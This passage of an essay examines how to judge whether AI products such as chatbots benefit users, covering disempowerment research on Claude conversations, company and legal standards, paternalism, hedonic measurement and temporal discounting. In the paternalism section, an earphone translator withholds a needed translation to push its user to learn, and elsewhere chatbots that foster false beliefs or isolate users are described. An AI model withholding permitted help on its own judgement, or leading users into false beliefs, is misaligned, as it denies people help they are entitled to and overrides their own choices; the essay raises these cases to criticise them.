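None of these studies settles whether skill is good for people in itself. Liu and colleagues care about fractions because people need them for algebra, and Balepur and colleagues want programmers to understand their code partly so they can prevent catastrophic errors. A hedonist can accept both reasons, since failing algebra and deleting a company's database are unpleasant. To support an objective list theory, we would need a case in which losing a skill doesn't affect how anyone feels. In such a case, an experiment could show that the person had lost the skill, but not that the loss made them worse off.

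### Acting on your own values

Some lost skills hardly seem to matter, such as the ability to navigate by the stars for someone who gains GPS, an example from Sharma and colleagues. They propose a narrower criterion, on which a person is *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make value judgements true to their values, or act on those values. The criterion resembles reflective preferences in that the values are the user's own. It is also partly objective, because a false belief counts against a conversation even if the user welcomes it.

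They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment, as when a user asks the chatbot whether her partner is a bad person and accepts its verdict. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which they found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A few conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately, and told Claude that the message hadn't felt like them.

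The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The above-average ratings mentioned at the start, for conversations that could distort beliefs or choices, come from this sample. Where there were signs of actual harm, users gave much lower ratings than average to conversations in which they had acted or judged against their own values, but above-average ratings to those in which they had come to believe something false.

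The low ratings are expected, because regret was one of the signs of harm that the researchers looked for. The high ratings are more worrying, since people who believe something false don't know it is false and have no reason to complain. A company could find such cases only by checking the beliefs. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate one.

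### What companies and laws ask for

AI companies now use some of this language. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. This approach combines an objective list with reflective preferences, and Anthropic doesn't say which should take priority if they conflict over a user's reliance.

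OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It says OpenAI also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates measure engagement and can't distinguish usefulness from dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with a section on users' real-world ties. The section is meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither document sets a target that an outsider could use to check whether users are flourishing.

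Laws mostly aim at narrower harms, and none of those described here requires a product to make its users' lives better. New York and California require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, and California requires regular break reminders for users the company knows are minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts feeds that use data about a minor to choose what to show, unless a parent consents. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to protecting autonomy, because it bans manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

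### The charge of paternalism

Late one night, Ray goes to a pharmacy because his granddaughter has a fever. Instead of translating, his earphones stay silent and then prompt him to try his own Portuguese first. Nobody would want this product, partly because of the timing. Ray is also an adult who has decided to spend his retirement on things other than learning Portuguese, and a company that withholds a translation for the sake of his personal growth puts its idea of a good life above his.

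If autonomy is on the list, the company also damages one of the things it is trying to protect. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if this is well meant. One of the students in the programming study asked what the point of learning all this was when the AI could build it. Many people could ask the same about something they use AI for, and "because it is good for you" is a weak answer to someone who has thought about it and disagrees.

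There are reasons to be more worried about companies than about other paternalists. A strict teacher affects thirty pupils, whose parents have different ideas, but a company that trains one chatbot can affect hundreds of millions of people, all in the same way. The company also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the list. If it sells companion chatbots, for example, it can say that relationships are good for everyone. Being made to learn may also do the most harm to the people who most need help. If a chatbot insists that a dyslexic man write the first draft of his application for benefits, he may give up, whereas a lawyer who is refused the same kind of help can ask her secretary.

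A defender of the list can reply that it describes what benefits people and doesn't permit anyone to force those benefits on them. We can think a friend would be better off if she stopped smoking and still not hide her cigarettes. This is a good reply for a researcher who only wants to measure welfare. It helps a developer less, because the developer has to decide whether a tutor gives answers or hints by default, and either choice will influence people.

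The other main objection is that philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. Knowledge and religion are on Finnis's list but not on Fletcher's, and there is no accepted way to decide who is right. A hedonist can say that friendship and knowledge both benefit us through our enjoyment of them, but someone who offers only a list can't explain what the two have in common. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being vary between cultures. A woman who asks her parents' permission before taking a job may seem to a researcher in California to lack autonomy, but she may see asking as part of being a good daughter.

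Even people who agreed on the list would lack the common scale that hedonists claim to have. Suppose that over ten years Ray would get 100 units of pleasure with the earphones and 90 if he learned Portuguese, because he would hate the lessons. Learning would be better for him only if knowing the language were worth more than 10 units of pleasure, and we can't work that out from any list. A company that wanted a single score for Ray's welfare would have to make up a number, and which product looked better could depend on the number it picked.

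### Judging products without running people's lives

A shorter list would attract less disagreement. John Rawls listed "primary goods", such as basic rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, which people need whatever else they want from life. Nussbaum's list is longer, but she asks only that everyone reach a threshold for each capability, and leaves people free not to use these capabilities. For AI assistants, a minimal list might include being safe, having someone to turn to, and not believing anything dangerously false. A chatbot that isolates its users or confirms their delusions would clearly fail. But most products would pass, and the list wouldn't help decide whether Ray should learn Portuguese.

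Another approach is to let users choose their own goals. If Ray says he wants to learn the language, the earphones could wait a few seconds before translating in a café but translate immediately in a pharmacy. This is no more paternalistic than a personal trainer. The approach also suits the programming students, who mostly wanted to be able to switch between the agent and the chatbot. However, many users will never state a goal, and some will later regret the one they set. The approach also comes close to judging benefit by reflective preferences, so it has the problem that Kirk and colleagues describe. If the assistant helps to form Ray's goals, his progress towards them is weaker evidence that the assistant is good for him.

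A third possibility is to protect people's capacities without telling them what to use them for. The most important are those people need to choose their goals and change their minds, such as finding out what is true, thinking about what they want, acting on it, and leaving a product that no longer suits them. A developer could test whether long-term users still have these capacities when the AI isn't there. Ray would pass, even if he chose not to learn Portuguese, as long as he could get a reliable account of what his lease says, decide whether to stay in Lisbon, and switch to another company's earphones without losing touch with his friends.

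This also suggests a reason to oppose a plan that someone with an eating disorder has made calmly. If her illness leaves her unable to balance anything else against her weight, it has damaged her ability to think about what she wants, and a chatbot that helps her stick to the plan makes this worse. This reason doesn't depend on her own preference or on anyone's idea of how she should look. But somebody has to judge whether she is unable to consider other things or just values them differently from us, and a chatbot may have only a few messages to go on.

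## Whether moments of pleasure can be measured and added

I made up the figures for Ray's ten years in Lisbon, which were 100 units of pleasure with his earphones and 90 with Portuguese lessons. Hedonists need real figures to exist, at least in principle, because they claim a common scale as one advantage of their theory over a list of separate goods. Adding the figures requires a neutral zero, units that mean the same at every moment, and moments whose value doesn't depend on what happens at other moments.

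### Zero and units

Which of two chats gave a user more total pleasure can depend on which point of the rating scale counts as neutral. Suppose he reports how he feels on a scale from 1 to 10, and averages 6 during a twenty-minute chat and 8 during a ten-minute one. Multiplying each average by the minutes gives 120 for the longer chat and 80 for the shorter one. But if he feels neither good nor bad at 5, and only points above 5 count as pleasure, the totals are 20 for the longer chat and 30 for the shorter one.

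Kahneman and colleagues think people can find this zero, and they compare it to feeling neither hot nor cold. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, after a while both hands feel neutral. The temperatures differ, but the neutral feeling is the same, and they argue that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" works the same way.

Establishing the units of pleasure is harder. The woman who chatted until two in the morning lost 2.5 units overall, because three good hours did not make up for a slightly worse day. That calculation assumed that a report of +3 stands for three times as much pleasure as a report of +1. Suppose instead that +3 stands for nine times as much as +1, +2 for four times as much, and +0.5 for a quarter as much. Her evening is then worth 14 units, her lost reading 0.5 and the loss the next day 12, so the evening counts as beneficial,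 with a net gain of 1.5 units, although her reports are exactly the same.

We can fix the units by asking how people trade intensity against time. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of someone who judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. We should then count −5 as twice as bad as −3, regardless of the original labels. The units then depend on people's judgements about such trades, which may be rough. Mitrouchev also doubts that every feeling fits on a single line from bad to good, and asks what one number could mean for someone eating chocolate while sad. A chatbot user can likewise be amused and lonely in the same minute.

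### Recording how people feel

Researchers collect the reports in several ways. In laboratories and hospitals, people can move a slider or give a rating every minute. In *experience sampling*, researchers prompt people at intervals during their daily lives to record how they feel. In the *day reconstruction method*, which Kahneman and others introduced in 2004, people divide the previous day into episodes and report how long each lasted and how they felt during it. Researchers can summarise records from either of the last two methods with the *U-index*, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant.

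| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slider or minute-by-minute rating | the rises and falls within one episode | the rest of the person's life |
| Experience sampling | feelings at a sample of moments, wherever the person is | moments when people ignore the prompt |
| Day reconstruction | how long each part of a day lasted and how it felt | changes within an episode, and whatever people misremember |
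| U-index | how much of the time feels bad | how bad or how good it feels |

The U-index avoids most of the problems with units because a person only has to say which of their feelings is strongest, but it does not measure how intense that feeling is. If sadness is a widower's strongest feeling for four of his 16 waking hours, his U-index is 25%. If a chatbot turned one of those hours from despair into mild sadness, it would help him a good deal, but his U-index would still be 25%. Changing an hour of slight sadness to slight amusement would lower it to about 19%.

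Anyone who averages over many users also has to assume that one person's +3 is roughly equal to another's. Some evidence for this comes from a Toronto hospital, where patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. For 53 patients, an observer made the minute-by-minute estimates instead. Kahneman and colleagues report that a score based on the observer's estimates correlated .71 with the patients' own later evaluations. But discomfort during a medical procedure is unusually easy to see, so I would not expect an observer to do as well with someone typing to a chatbot.

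### From four axioms to an integral

Kahneman and colleagues justify adding these numbers, rather than combining them in some other way, by deriving the sum from a few assumptions, or axioms, about when one stretch of experience is better than another.

1. Adding a neutral stretch changes nothing.
2. Making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse.
3. Replacing one stretch with a better one makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it.
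4. If two stretches of experience are compared and both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same.

The first three are enough to show that the total must have the form

total utility = ∫ f(u(t)) dt

where f converts reported feelings into amounts that we can add. It never decreases, and f(0) = 0. To see why, divide a day into equal parts. By the third axiom, we can judge each part separately, and a theorem about separable preferences then lets us write the total as a sum with one function for each part. By the first axiom, an hour at +3 followed by a neutral hour is worth the same as a neutral hour followed by an hour at +3, since each is worth just what the hour at +3 is worth. The functions must therefore all be the same. Making the parts shorter and shorter turns the sum into an integral.

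The fourth axiom removes the need for f. Suppose two days are identical, each at level x in the morning and neutral in the afternoon. If we raise the morning of one day by e and the afternoon of the other by e, the axiom requires the days to remain equally good, so f(x + e) = f(x) + f(e). A function that never decreases can satisfy this for all x and e only if its graph is a straight line, so we can add the reports without transforming them first.

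Most people would readily accept the first axiom, but it rules out discounting later moments, because adding a neutral hour at the start of a day delays everything after it without changing the total. We consider in the next section whether to accept that. Kahneman and colleagues leave to others the separate value judgement of whether pleasure is what we should add.

### Memory does not add

People break these rules in a predictable way when they look back on an experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless films of scenes such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each film. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and after each film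 they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. Overall ratings of the pleasant films averaged 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The average of viewers' feelings at the most intense moment and at the end did predict their ratings, a pattern called *peak-end evaluation*. This average correlated .77 with the ratings for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones. Once Kahneman and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between ratings and duration was .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones, a result called *duration neglect*. Similarly, the Toronto patients' later ratings correlated .67 with the peak-end average and only .03 with duration, even though their colonoscopies, which averaged 23 minutes, varied a great deal in length.

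If people judge a painful procedure by its peak and its end, adding a stretch of milder pain at the end should improve their memory of it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this on 682 patients in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which made the procedure about a minute longer on average. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, against 4.9 for the others. The peak-end average fell by almost the same amount, from 5.3 to about 4.9.

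The trial's results are less clear-cut than people often suggest. Average pain correlated more strongly with patients' ratings (.56) than peak pain (.44) or pain in the final minutes (.33) did alone, so the ratings did reflect the rest of the procedure to some extent. Multiplying average pain by average duration also gives similar totals for the two groups, roughly 99 and 97, because one mild minute adds very little compared with the differences between patients. We can be confident that the extra minute added discomfort because it followed a complete procedure, but the group totals don't show it.

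An earlier experiment avoids this problem because each person had both experiences. In one trial, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one. There is good reason to call this choice a mistake by the volunteers' own standards, because everyone took their hand out as soon as they could, and Kahneman and colleagues found that people who compare two such experiences on paper nearly always choose the shorter.

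People can neglect duration even when they don't have to rely on memory. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) point out that the original demonstration of duration neglect gave people lists of someone else's discomfort ratings. The participants judged a series of 2, 5, 8 and 4 to be less unpleasant than one of 2, 5 and 8. A user who scrolled back through a whole conversation might therefore still pay little attention to its length. The peak-end pattern itself seems well supported. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the available studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration or of how an experience began.

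### What a rating at the end of a session measures

Suppose a woman spends twenty minutes planning a walking holiday with a chatbot, and her pleasure is +6 on a scale from −10 to +10. In the last minute, she has trouble saving the plan, and her pleasure drops to +2. Her neighbour has a five-minute chat at +6 throughout.

| Session | Total utility | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes at +6, then 1 minute at +2 | 122 | 4 |
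| 5 minutes at +6 | 30 | 6 |

If their ratings follow the peak-end pattern, a company will conclude that the neighbour had the better session, although the woman had four times as much pleasure. She had more pleasure whatever units we choose, because her session contains everything in the neighbour's and more. Cutting her last minute, which was pleasant, would raise her peak-end score from 4 to 6 but lower her total pleasure to 120.

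Chats may not follow the pattern as closely as films and colonoscopies do. Kahneman and colleagues note that their participants were passive and that none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. The woman may also be rating the holiday plan, and taking longer to make it doesn't make it better. Ignoring the time would then be reasonable, but her rating wouldn't be a report of pleasure.

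Asking users to rate a chat as soon as it ends may give too much weight to its final moments. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes psychological research in which recent information weighs most heavily when people give their judgement without delay. Developers can instead ask about each reply, as in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026). This relies less on memory, but it still measures satisfaction with replies rather than pleasure. The benchmark also models where each user draws the line between a 3 and a 4, or a 4 and a 5, since users differ. Adding up such scores would favour a chatbot that spread one good answer over three replies over one that gave it in a single reply.

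Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how they felt on average, then multiplying the two answers. A company already knows roughly how long a chat lasted, so it would only have to ask how the user felt on average. Even if the woman gave her peak-end score of 4 as her average, the product would be 84 for her and 30 for her neighbour, which at least ranks the sessions correctly.

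### Whether moments are independent

Mitrouchev concludes that the third axiom is plausible only for episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. A beer is better after a football match than before it, so its value seems to depend on what came earlier. In Mitrouchev's example, if John plays first, he enjoys the match at 6 and the beer at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he gets 5 from the beer and −3 from running around on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

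But the axiom is about the order of feelings, not events. Changing the order of the events changed how John felt, so the sum correctly fell from 13 to 2. The axiom would be false only if a moment at 6 followed by a moment at 7 were worth more or less than the same two moments in reverse, with John's feelings otherwise the same, and his figures give us no reason to think that.

The football case makes the measure hard to use. A company can't calculate a chat's value from one evening and then add it to the total for another. An episode's total measures its benefit only if the episode could be added to a life without changing anything else in it, and this is hardly ever true. Even a colonoscopy brings worry beforehand and relief afterwards, and may affect whether someone comes back for the next one. We can extend the period to include these effects, but others will usually fall outside it until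 it covers the person's whole life. On this view, we may be able to judge very few episodes, or none, by their own totals.

People's reports of how they feel can also be incomplete. A patient who rates only her pain leaves out her fear and her hope, and a user who is asked how he is enjoying a chat may not mention that he has been anxious about his job all day. A hedonist can accept this because he has already defined benefit as a difference between two whole lives. But the pleasure of a session is then at best one part of the calculation, and a company can't treat it as a property of its product.

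### Getting used to things

People also get used to what they have, which psychologists call *hedonic adaptation*. This can start quickly. In the film study, students watching a puppy play with a flower ended 1.7 points above neutral after a 33-second clip and slightly below neutral after a 100-second one. As evidence of adaptation over longer periods, Kahneman and colleagues cite research suggesting that lottery winners are not particularly happy and that paraplegics are not always miserable, which they note surprises most people. Familiarity can also increase enjoyment, and people are bad at predicting which effect it will have. In two experiments, people could not tell in advance whether having yogurt, ice cream or music repeatedly for a week would make them like it more or less.

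If pleasure fades, u(t) falls, and the sum is lower than it would have been had the pleasure lasted. A hedonist has no reason to object, since a chatbot that no longer amuses someone no longer benefits him in that way. A company that multiplied the pleasure of his first week by 52 would overestimate his benefit over the year.

The more serious possibility is that a person's reports change while their feelings don't. Suppose a man reports +4 during his first week with a witty chatbot and +1 in the tenth. He may enjoy it less, or he may enjoy it just as much but call the same feeling +1 because he now expects more from a good evening. His reports would be identical either way, but we should add them as they stand only if he enjoys it less. Mitrouchev makes a similar point about someone who becomes rich enough for caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as she did, and doubts that her neutral point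 stays the same.

Kahneman and colleagues assume that the scale stays constant, and admit that this probably fails when we compare a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. The assumption is reasonable within a twenty-minute procedure. Over the months that matter for a chatbot, someone would have to check it, perhaps by asking the man to rate the same familiar experiences, such as a hot bath, at the start and at the end. If his ratings of the bath fell as much as his ratings of the chatbot, this would suggest that his scale had moved, though he might also have come to enjoy baths less.

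### The shape of a life

Kahneman later lost confidence in the project. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and with the story they tell about them, more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. Mitrouchev suggests that we might then judge welfare by remembered utility. A hedonist can reply that a good memory already counts whenever someone enjoys recalling it. Also, if remembered utility were the whole of welfare, the toaster shocks that the patient with amnesia forgets would do him no harm, which is wrong.

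The philosopher David Velleman gives a different reason to care about the story. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he compares two lives with the same sum of good and bad moments, one that starts badly and steadily improves and another that starts well and steadily worsens. Most of us would prefer the first and call it the better life.

One explanation is that later moments count for more, which the formula could reflect by giving them more weight. Velleman disagrees, and he compares two marriages. In one life, a couple have ten bad years, learn from them, and are happy together afterwards. In the other, the ten bad years end in divorce, and the person is just as happy with someone new. Velleman thinks the first life may be better because the bad years contributed to the later happiness instead of being wasted. If the two lives feel equally good at every moment, any choice of weights gives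 them the same total, since each weight multiplies the same number in both.

Hedonists have a fairly good answer to the example of two lives with different shapes. A life that improves normally includes hope early on and satisfaction later, while one that declines includes dread and regret. It is hard to exclude these feelings when we imagine that the two lives contain equal sums of pleasure. People's preference for improvement is also suspiciously general. Ariely and Loewenstein list studies that found it for payments, holidays, queues and pain. If a better ending can make people choose an extra half-minute in cold water, it might also make them overrate a life that ends well.

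This doesn't help with the marriages, which have the same ending. The hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the person, and that we are responding to a better story. People who thought the deceived businessman was no worse off will find this easier to accept than people who thought he was. But Velleman's argument applies more widely than the businessman's case, because it doesn't depend on what makes a moment good. Suppose we scored each month of the life of the man who fell out with his brother for friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. If the brothers later became closer because of what they had learned from the quarrel, Velleman would say that the bad months had become worth more to him than their scores, which adding up the scores would miss.

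## Whether later pleasure should count for less

Anyone who adds up moments of pleasure has to decide whether an hour next year adds as much as the same hour today. This can settle whether a product counts as a benefit at all. Suppose that an app makes a man's first week 3 units better than it would have been without the app. Each of the next ten weeks is then 1 unit worse, because he sleeps badly and sees less of his friends. With equal weights the total is 3 − 10 = −7. With a weekly discount factor δ it is

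V = 3 − (δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰)

| Weekly factor | Rough horizon | Weight on the tenth bad week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | −7 |
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 0.35 | −2.9 |
| 0.76 | about 4 weeks | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 0.7 | about 3 weeks | 0.03 | +0.7 |

The man's eleven weeks are the same in every row, but the app counts as good for him when the factor is below about 0.76. The reverse happens with a strict tutor that lowers a student's pleasure by 3 units in the first week and raises it by 1 in each of the next ten. The tutor's total is +7 with equal weights and −0.7 with a factor of 0.7, so a developer who used 0.7 would keep the app and drop the tutor.

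The rough horizon is 1/(1 − δ), the sum of all the weights 1 + δ + δ² and so on. With a weekly factor of 0.9, feeling +1 every week for ever gives the same score as feeling +1 for ten weeks with equal weights. About 35% of the total weight still falls after the first ten weeks, so the horizon is not a cut-off. It is mainly useful for checking what a factor means for a given time step. If the step is a day, even a factor as close to 1 as 0.99 gives a horizon of only 100 days, and a pleasure a year away counts for less than 3% of the same pleasure today.

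### Reasons about value and reasons about prediction

People give several reasons for giving later moments less weight, and most have nothing to do with how much those moments are worth. Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that in 1871 the economist W. S. Jevons multiplied the value of a future good by its probability, p, and by a second factor, q, for how much less people care about it because it is in the future. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would keep p and ignore q.

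A preference for the present as such belongs in q. It is a claim about value, because it would apply even to someone who knew exactly how every later week would feel.

The probability p should account for uncertainty. A single discount factor can't do this because each effect needs its own probability. For example, a debt due in March may be more certain than a bad night's sleep tomorrow. Uncertainty also doesn't always make an effect smaller on average. If a week at −1 could equally well turn out to be 0 or −2, the forecast should still be −1. Uncertainty matters only in forecasts, so it gives no reason to discount the eleven weeks once they are over and recorded.

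The chance that the user dies also belongs in the forecast, since u(t) is zero after death, but it changes the forecast very little for most people. If a weekly factor of 0.9 represented the chance of surviving each week, fewer than one user in 200 would be alive after a year.

Users leave apps much faster than they die, so a weekly factor of 0.9 could easily describe an app that loses 10% of its remaining users every week. This justifies discounting only if the harm stops when a user deletes the app. In that case, the average user can expect a total of about −2.9, and the factor gives the right forecast. If the harm continues because the user's friends have stopped calling, the forecast should stay at −7, even though the company no longer has data about him.

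The last reason is mathematical convenience. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard formula, with its constant factor, in 1937. Callender notes that Samuelson called many of its assumptions arbitrary and wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Discounting can also keep an endless sum finite, but one person's life ends, so their total is finite anyway. (The next section discusses discounted rewards in the training of recommender systems.)

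Discounting pleasure is also different from discounting money, though the two are easy to confuse. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, points out that someone who can borrow or lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year, since they can exchange one for the other. This doesn't mean that they care less about next year's happiness. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the future*, similarly argues that one can consistently discount goods sold on markets while refusing to discount well-being. The good reasons a company may have for discounting next year's revenue are therefore not reasons to give less weight to how people will feel next year.

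### Exponential and hyperbolic weights

The weights δᵗ are called *exponential*, and they shrink by the same proportion at every step. *Hyperbolic* weights shrink quickly at first and then more slowly. A common form is

w(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The shape can matter as much as the steepness. If we choose k so that next week counts at 0.7, the tenth bad week counts at 0.19 instead of 0.03, and the man's total is −0.5 instead of +0.7.

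Hyperbolic weights fit some common choices better than a constant factor does. In a pattern that Callender takes from the economist Richard Thaler, people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. A constant factor can't produce this pattern, because delaying both payments by a year multiplies their values by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

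The same thing can happen with pleasure. Suppose that a woman can either stay up with a chatbot on Friday, for 4 units, or go to bed early and enjoy a long walk on Saturday, for 6. Her weights are hyperbolic with k = 1 per day. On Monday the chat is worth 4/5 = 0.8 to her and the walk 6/6 = 1, so she plans to walk. On Friday the chat is worth 4 and the walk 6/2 = 3, so she stays up. If she had used a constant factor of 0.5 per day, she would have preferred the chat on both days and stuck to her plan, though it might have been a bad one.

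Ramsey noticed the problem decades before anyone tested for it. If people in 1928 discounted steeply for the first fifty years and gently after that, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the steep one. Economists usually take a 1955 theorem by Robert Strotz to show that only exponential discounting avoids such conflicts, and many now treat exponential discounting as the rational way to discount.

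Callender objects that the dollar choices don't show a change of mind, because people make both on the same day. To find a real reversal, a researcher has to ask them again later, as a study he cites from rural Nigeria did. About 43% of the participants were inconsistent over time, but only about half of these had also departed from a constant discount rate when choosing on a single day.

A more important limitation for judging benefit is that Strotz's argument concerns the form of the weights, not their size. A factor of 0.1 is consistent, and so is a factor of 1, which means no discounting at all. The argument shows how to discount consistently, but it is not a reason to discount.

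### The case for equal weights

Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, found a self-evident element in the principle of prudence. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, quotes his formulation: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Sidgwick allowed that we may prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will be better able to enjoy it then. In the formula, certainty affects the forecast and a greater capacity for enjoyment raises u(t), but neither changes w(t).

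Brink calls this view *temporal neutrality*. It means that the timing of a good or harm in someone's life has no importance in itself. It applies to friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, so people who reject hedonism face the same question. Someone can accept temporal neutrality and still think that an improving life is better than a declining one, because that means the order of events adds value to the whole life, not that later years deserve more concern.

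Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination, although he also worked out what would follow from a constant discount rate. He was mainly asking how much a nation should save, where discounting can favour people alive now over people not yet born. Discounting within one life need not harm anyone else, so the objection there is that it is imprudent rather than unfair, and that objection needs a separate argument.

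Brink argues that a person can reasonably give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year because the same person makes the sacrifice and is compensated for it. When one person suffers so that another can benefit, the first may get nothing in return, so it may not be reasonable to trade one person's life against another's in the same way. The man with the app makes a bad trade within his own life, because he gains 3 units and loses 10.

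A critic could reply that nothing in the man's tenth week compensates the man in his first. Brink answers that if we divide a life into separate parties, we have no good place to stop. A single instant of a person doesn't last long enough to act or to be compensated. Longer stretches overlap, so any given day belongs to indefinitely many of them. So the whole person is the most natural candidate for the one who gains or loses.

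Another argument for equal weights concerns when the evaluation takes place. If we use a factor of 0.7 and want the verdict on the app to be the same in the tenth bad week as on the first day, the first week must still count for 35 times as much as the tenth bad one, even though it is now further away. People don't think like this. Callender describes someone who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. But if we discount the past as well, the app is good for the man on the day he installs it and bad for him ten weeks later, although nothing unexpected has happened. How well someone's life went shouldn't depend on when we ask, and Kahneman and colleagues, whose axioms require equal weights, point out that total utility is not judged from any particular date.

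Callender doubts that we can separate time from everything that comes with it. As people get older, their tastes and capacities change, and knowing they will die within a certain number of years gives them reasons to plan differently. He therefore thinks it is often rational not to discount at a constant rate. He also warns against the opposite mistake of putting off happiness for too long. These are good points about planning, but a record of how someone felt already includes the effects of ageing and changed tastes. If a man no longer enjoys loud concerts at sixty, his u(t) at the concert is already low, so we don't need to lower its weight too.

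### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit offered a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on time itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters in a person's survival includes *psychological connectedness*, meaning direct links such as memories, lasting beliefs, and intentions later carried out. A woman of twenty has many such links to herself at twenty-one and fewer to herself at seventy. Parfit suggested that she could rationally care less about herself at seventy because connectedness, one of her reasons for caring about her future, is weaker.

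Brink objects that, on Parfit's suggestion, people would have less reason of self-interest to make some of the changes that would benefit them most. An addict who recovers, or a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance, may change so much that few links to the earlier self remain. Brink adds that change doesn't have to break connections, because a person who thinks hard and revises her ideals is connected to her later self through that thinking. He also argues that personal identity should depend on *continuity*, an unbroken chain of overlapping links, which can hold between a person's selves at twenty and seventy even if few links connect them directly.

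Brink's last reply, which matters most here, is that all the periods of a woman's life are equally parts of it, however closely they resemble each other. Parfit had considered this and answered that all my relatives are equally my relatives, yet my cousin has a weaker claim to my estate than my children. Brink responds that the estate belongs to one member of the family, and that we should instead imagine dividing something the whole family owns. Parfit's comparison seems fair if we are asking what the woman has reason to care about at twenty. But welfare is about how well her life goes for her, and Brink's comparison is better for that question.

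Even if Parfit is right, his argument can't support the factors in the table. A factor of 0.76 a week gives the man's feelings ten weeks later only 6% of their full weight. To justify that, his connection to himself ten weeks later would have to be correspondingly weak, which might be the case after a severe brain injury but isn't for someone who has been sleeping badly. There is also no reason to expect connectedness to fall by the same proportion every week.

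Weighting by connectedness would also favor products that weaken a user's ties to his later self. If a chatbot gradually replaced his beliefs, habits and friends, the misery it caused his later self would count for less. And if the later self really were like another person, a company could not justify harming him by citing the earlier self's pleasure.

### The user's own impatience

The man might say that it is his life and he would rather enjoy himself now. Mitrouchev argues that people may have personal reasons to weight times differently, giving the example of someone who cares more about his evenings with his cat than about getting up for work. But this person seems to care about the activity rather than its timing. If playing with the cat is more pleasant than the morning is unpleasant, u(t) can reflect that without any special weight on evenings.

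Parfit imagined people whose preferences depend on dates themselves. One cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Another cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after that. Parfit thought both irrational, because a date is no reason to mind a pain less. Mitrouchev asks whether people always need a reason for such preferences.

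A hedonist doesn't have to settle this, since the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, whatever the man thinks beforehand. Someone who judges benefit by reflective preferences has to take the app user's impatience more seriously. If the user understood what the ten bad weeks would be like and still chose the app after calm thought, he got what he wanted. But in the eighth week he may wish, just as calmly, that he had chosen differently. The earlier distinction between impulsive and reflective selves can't decide between these two preferences, because both are reflective.

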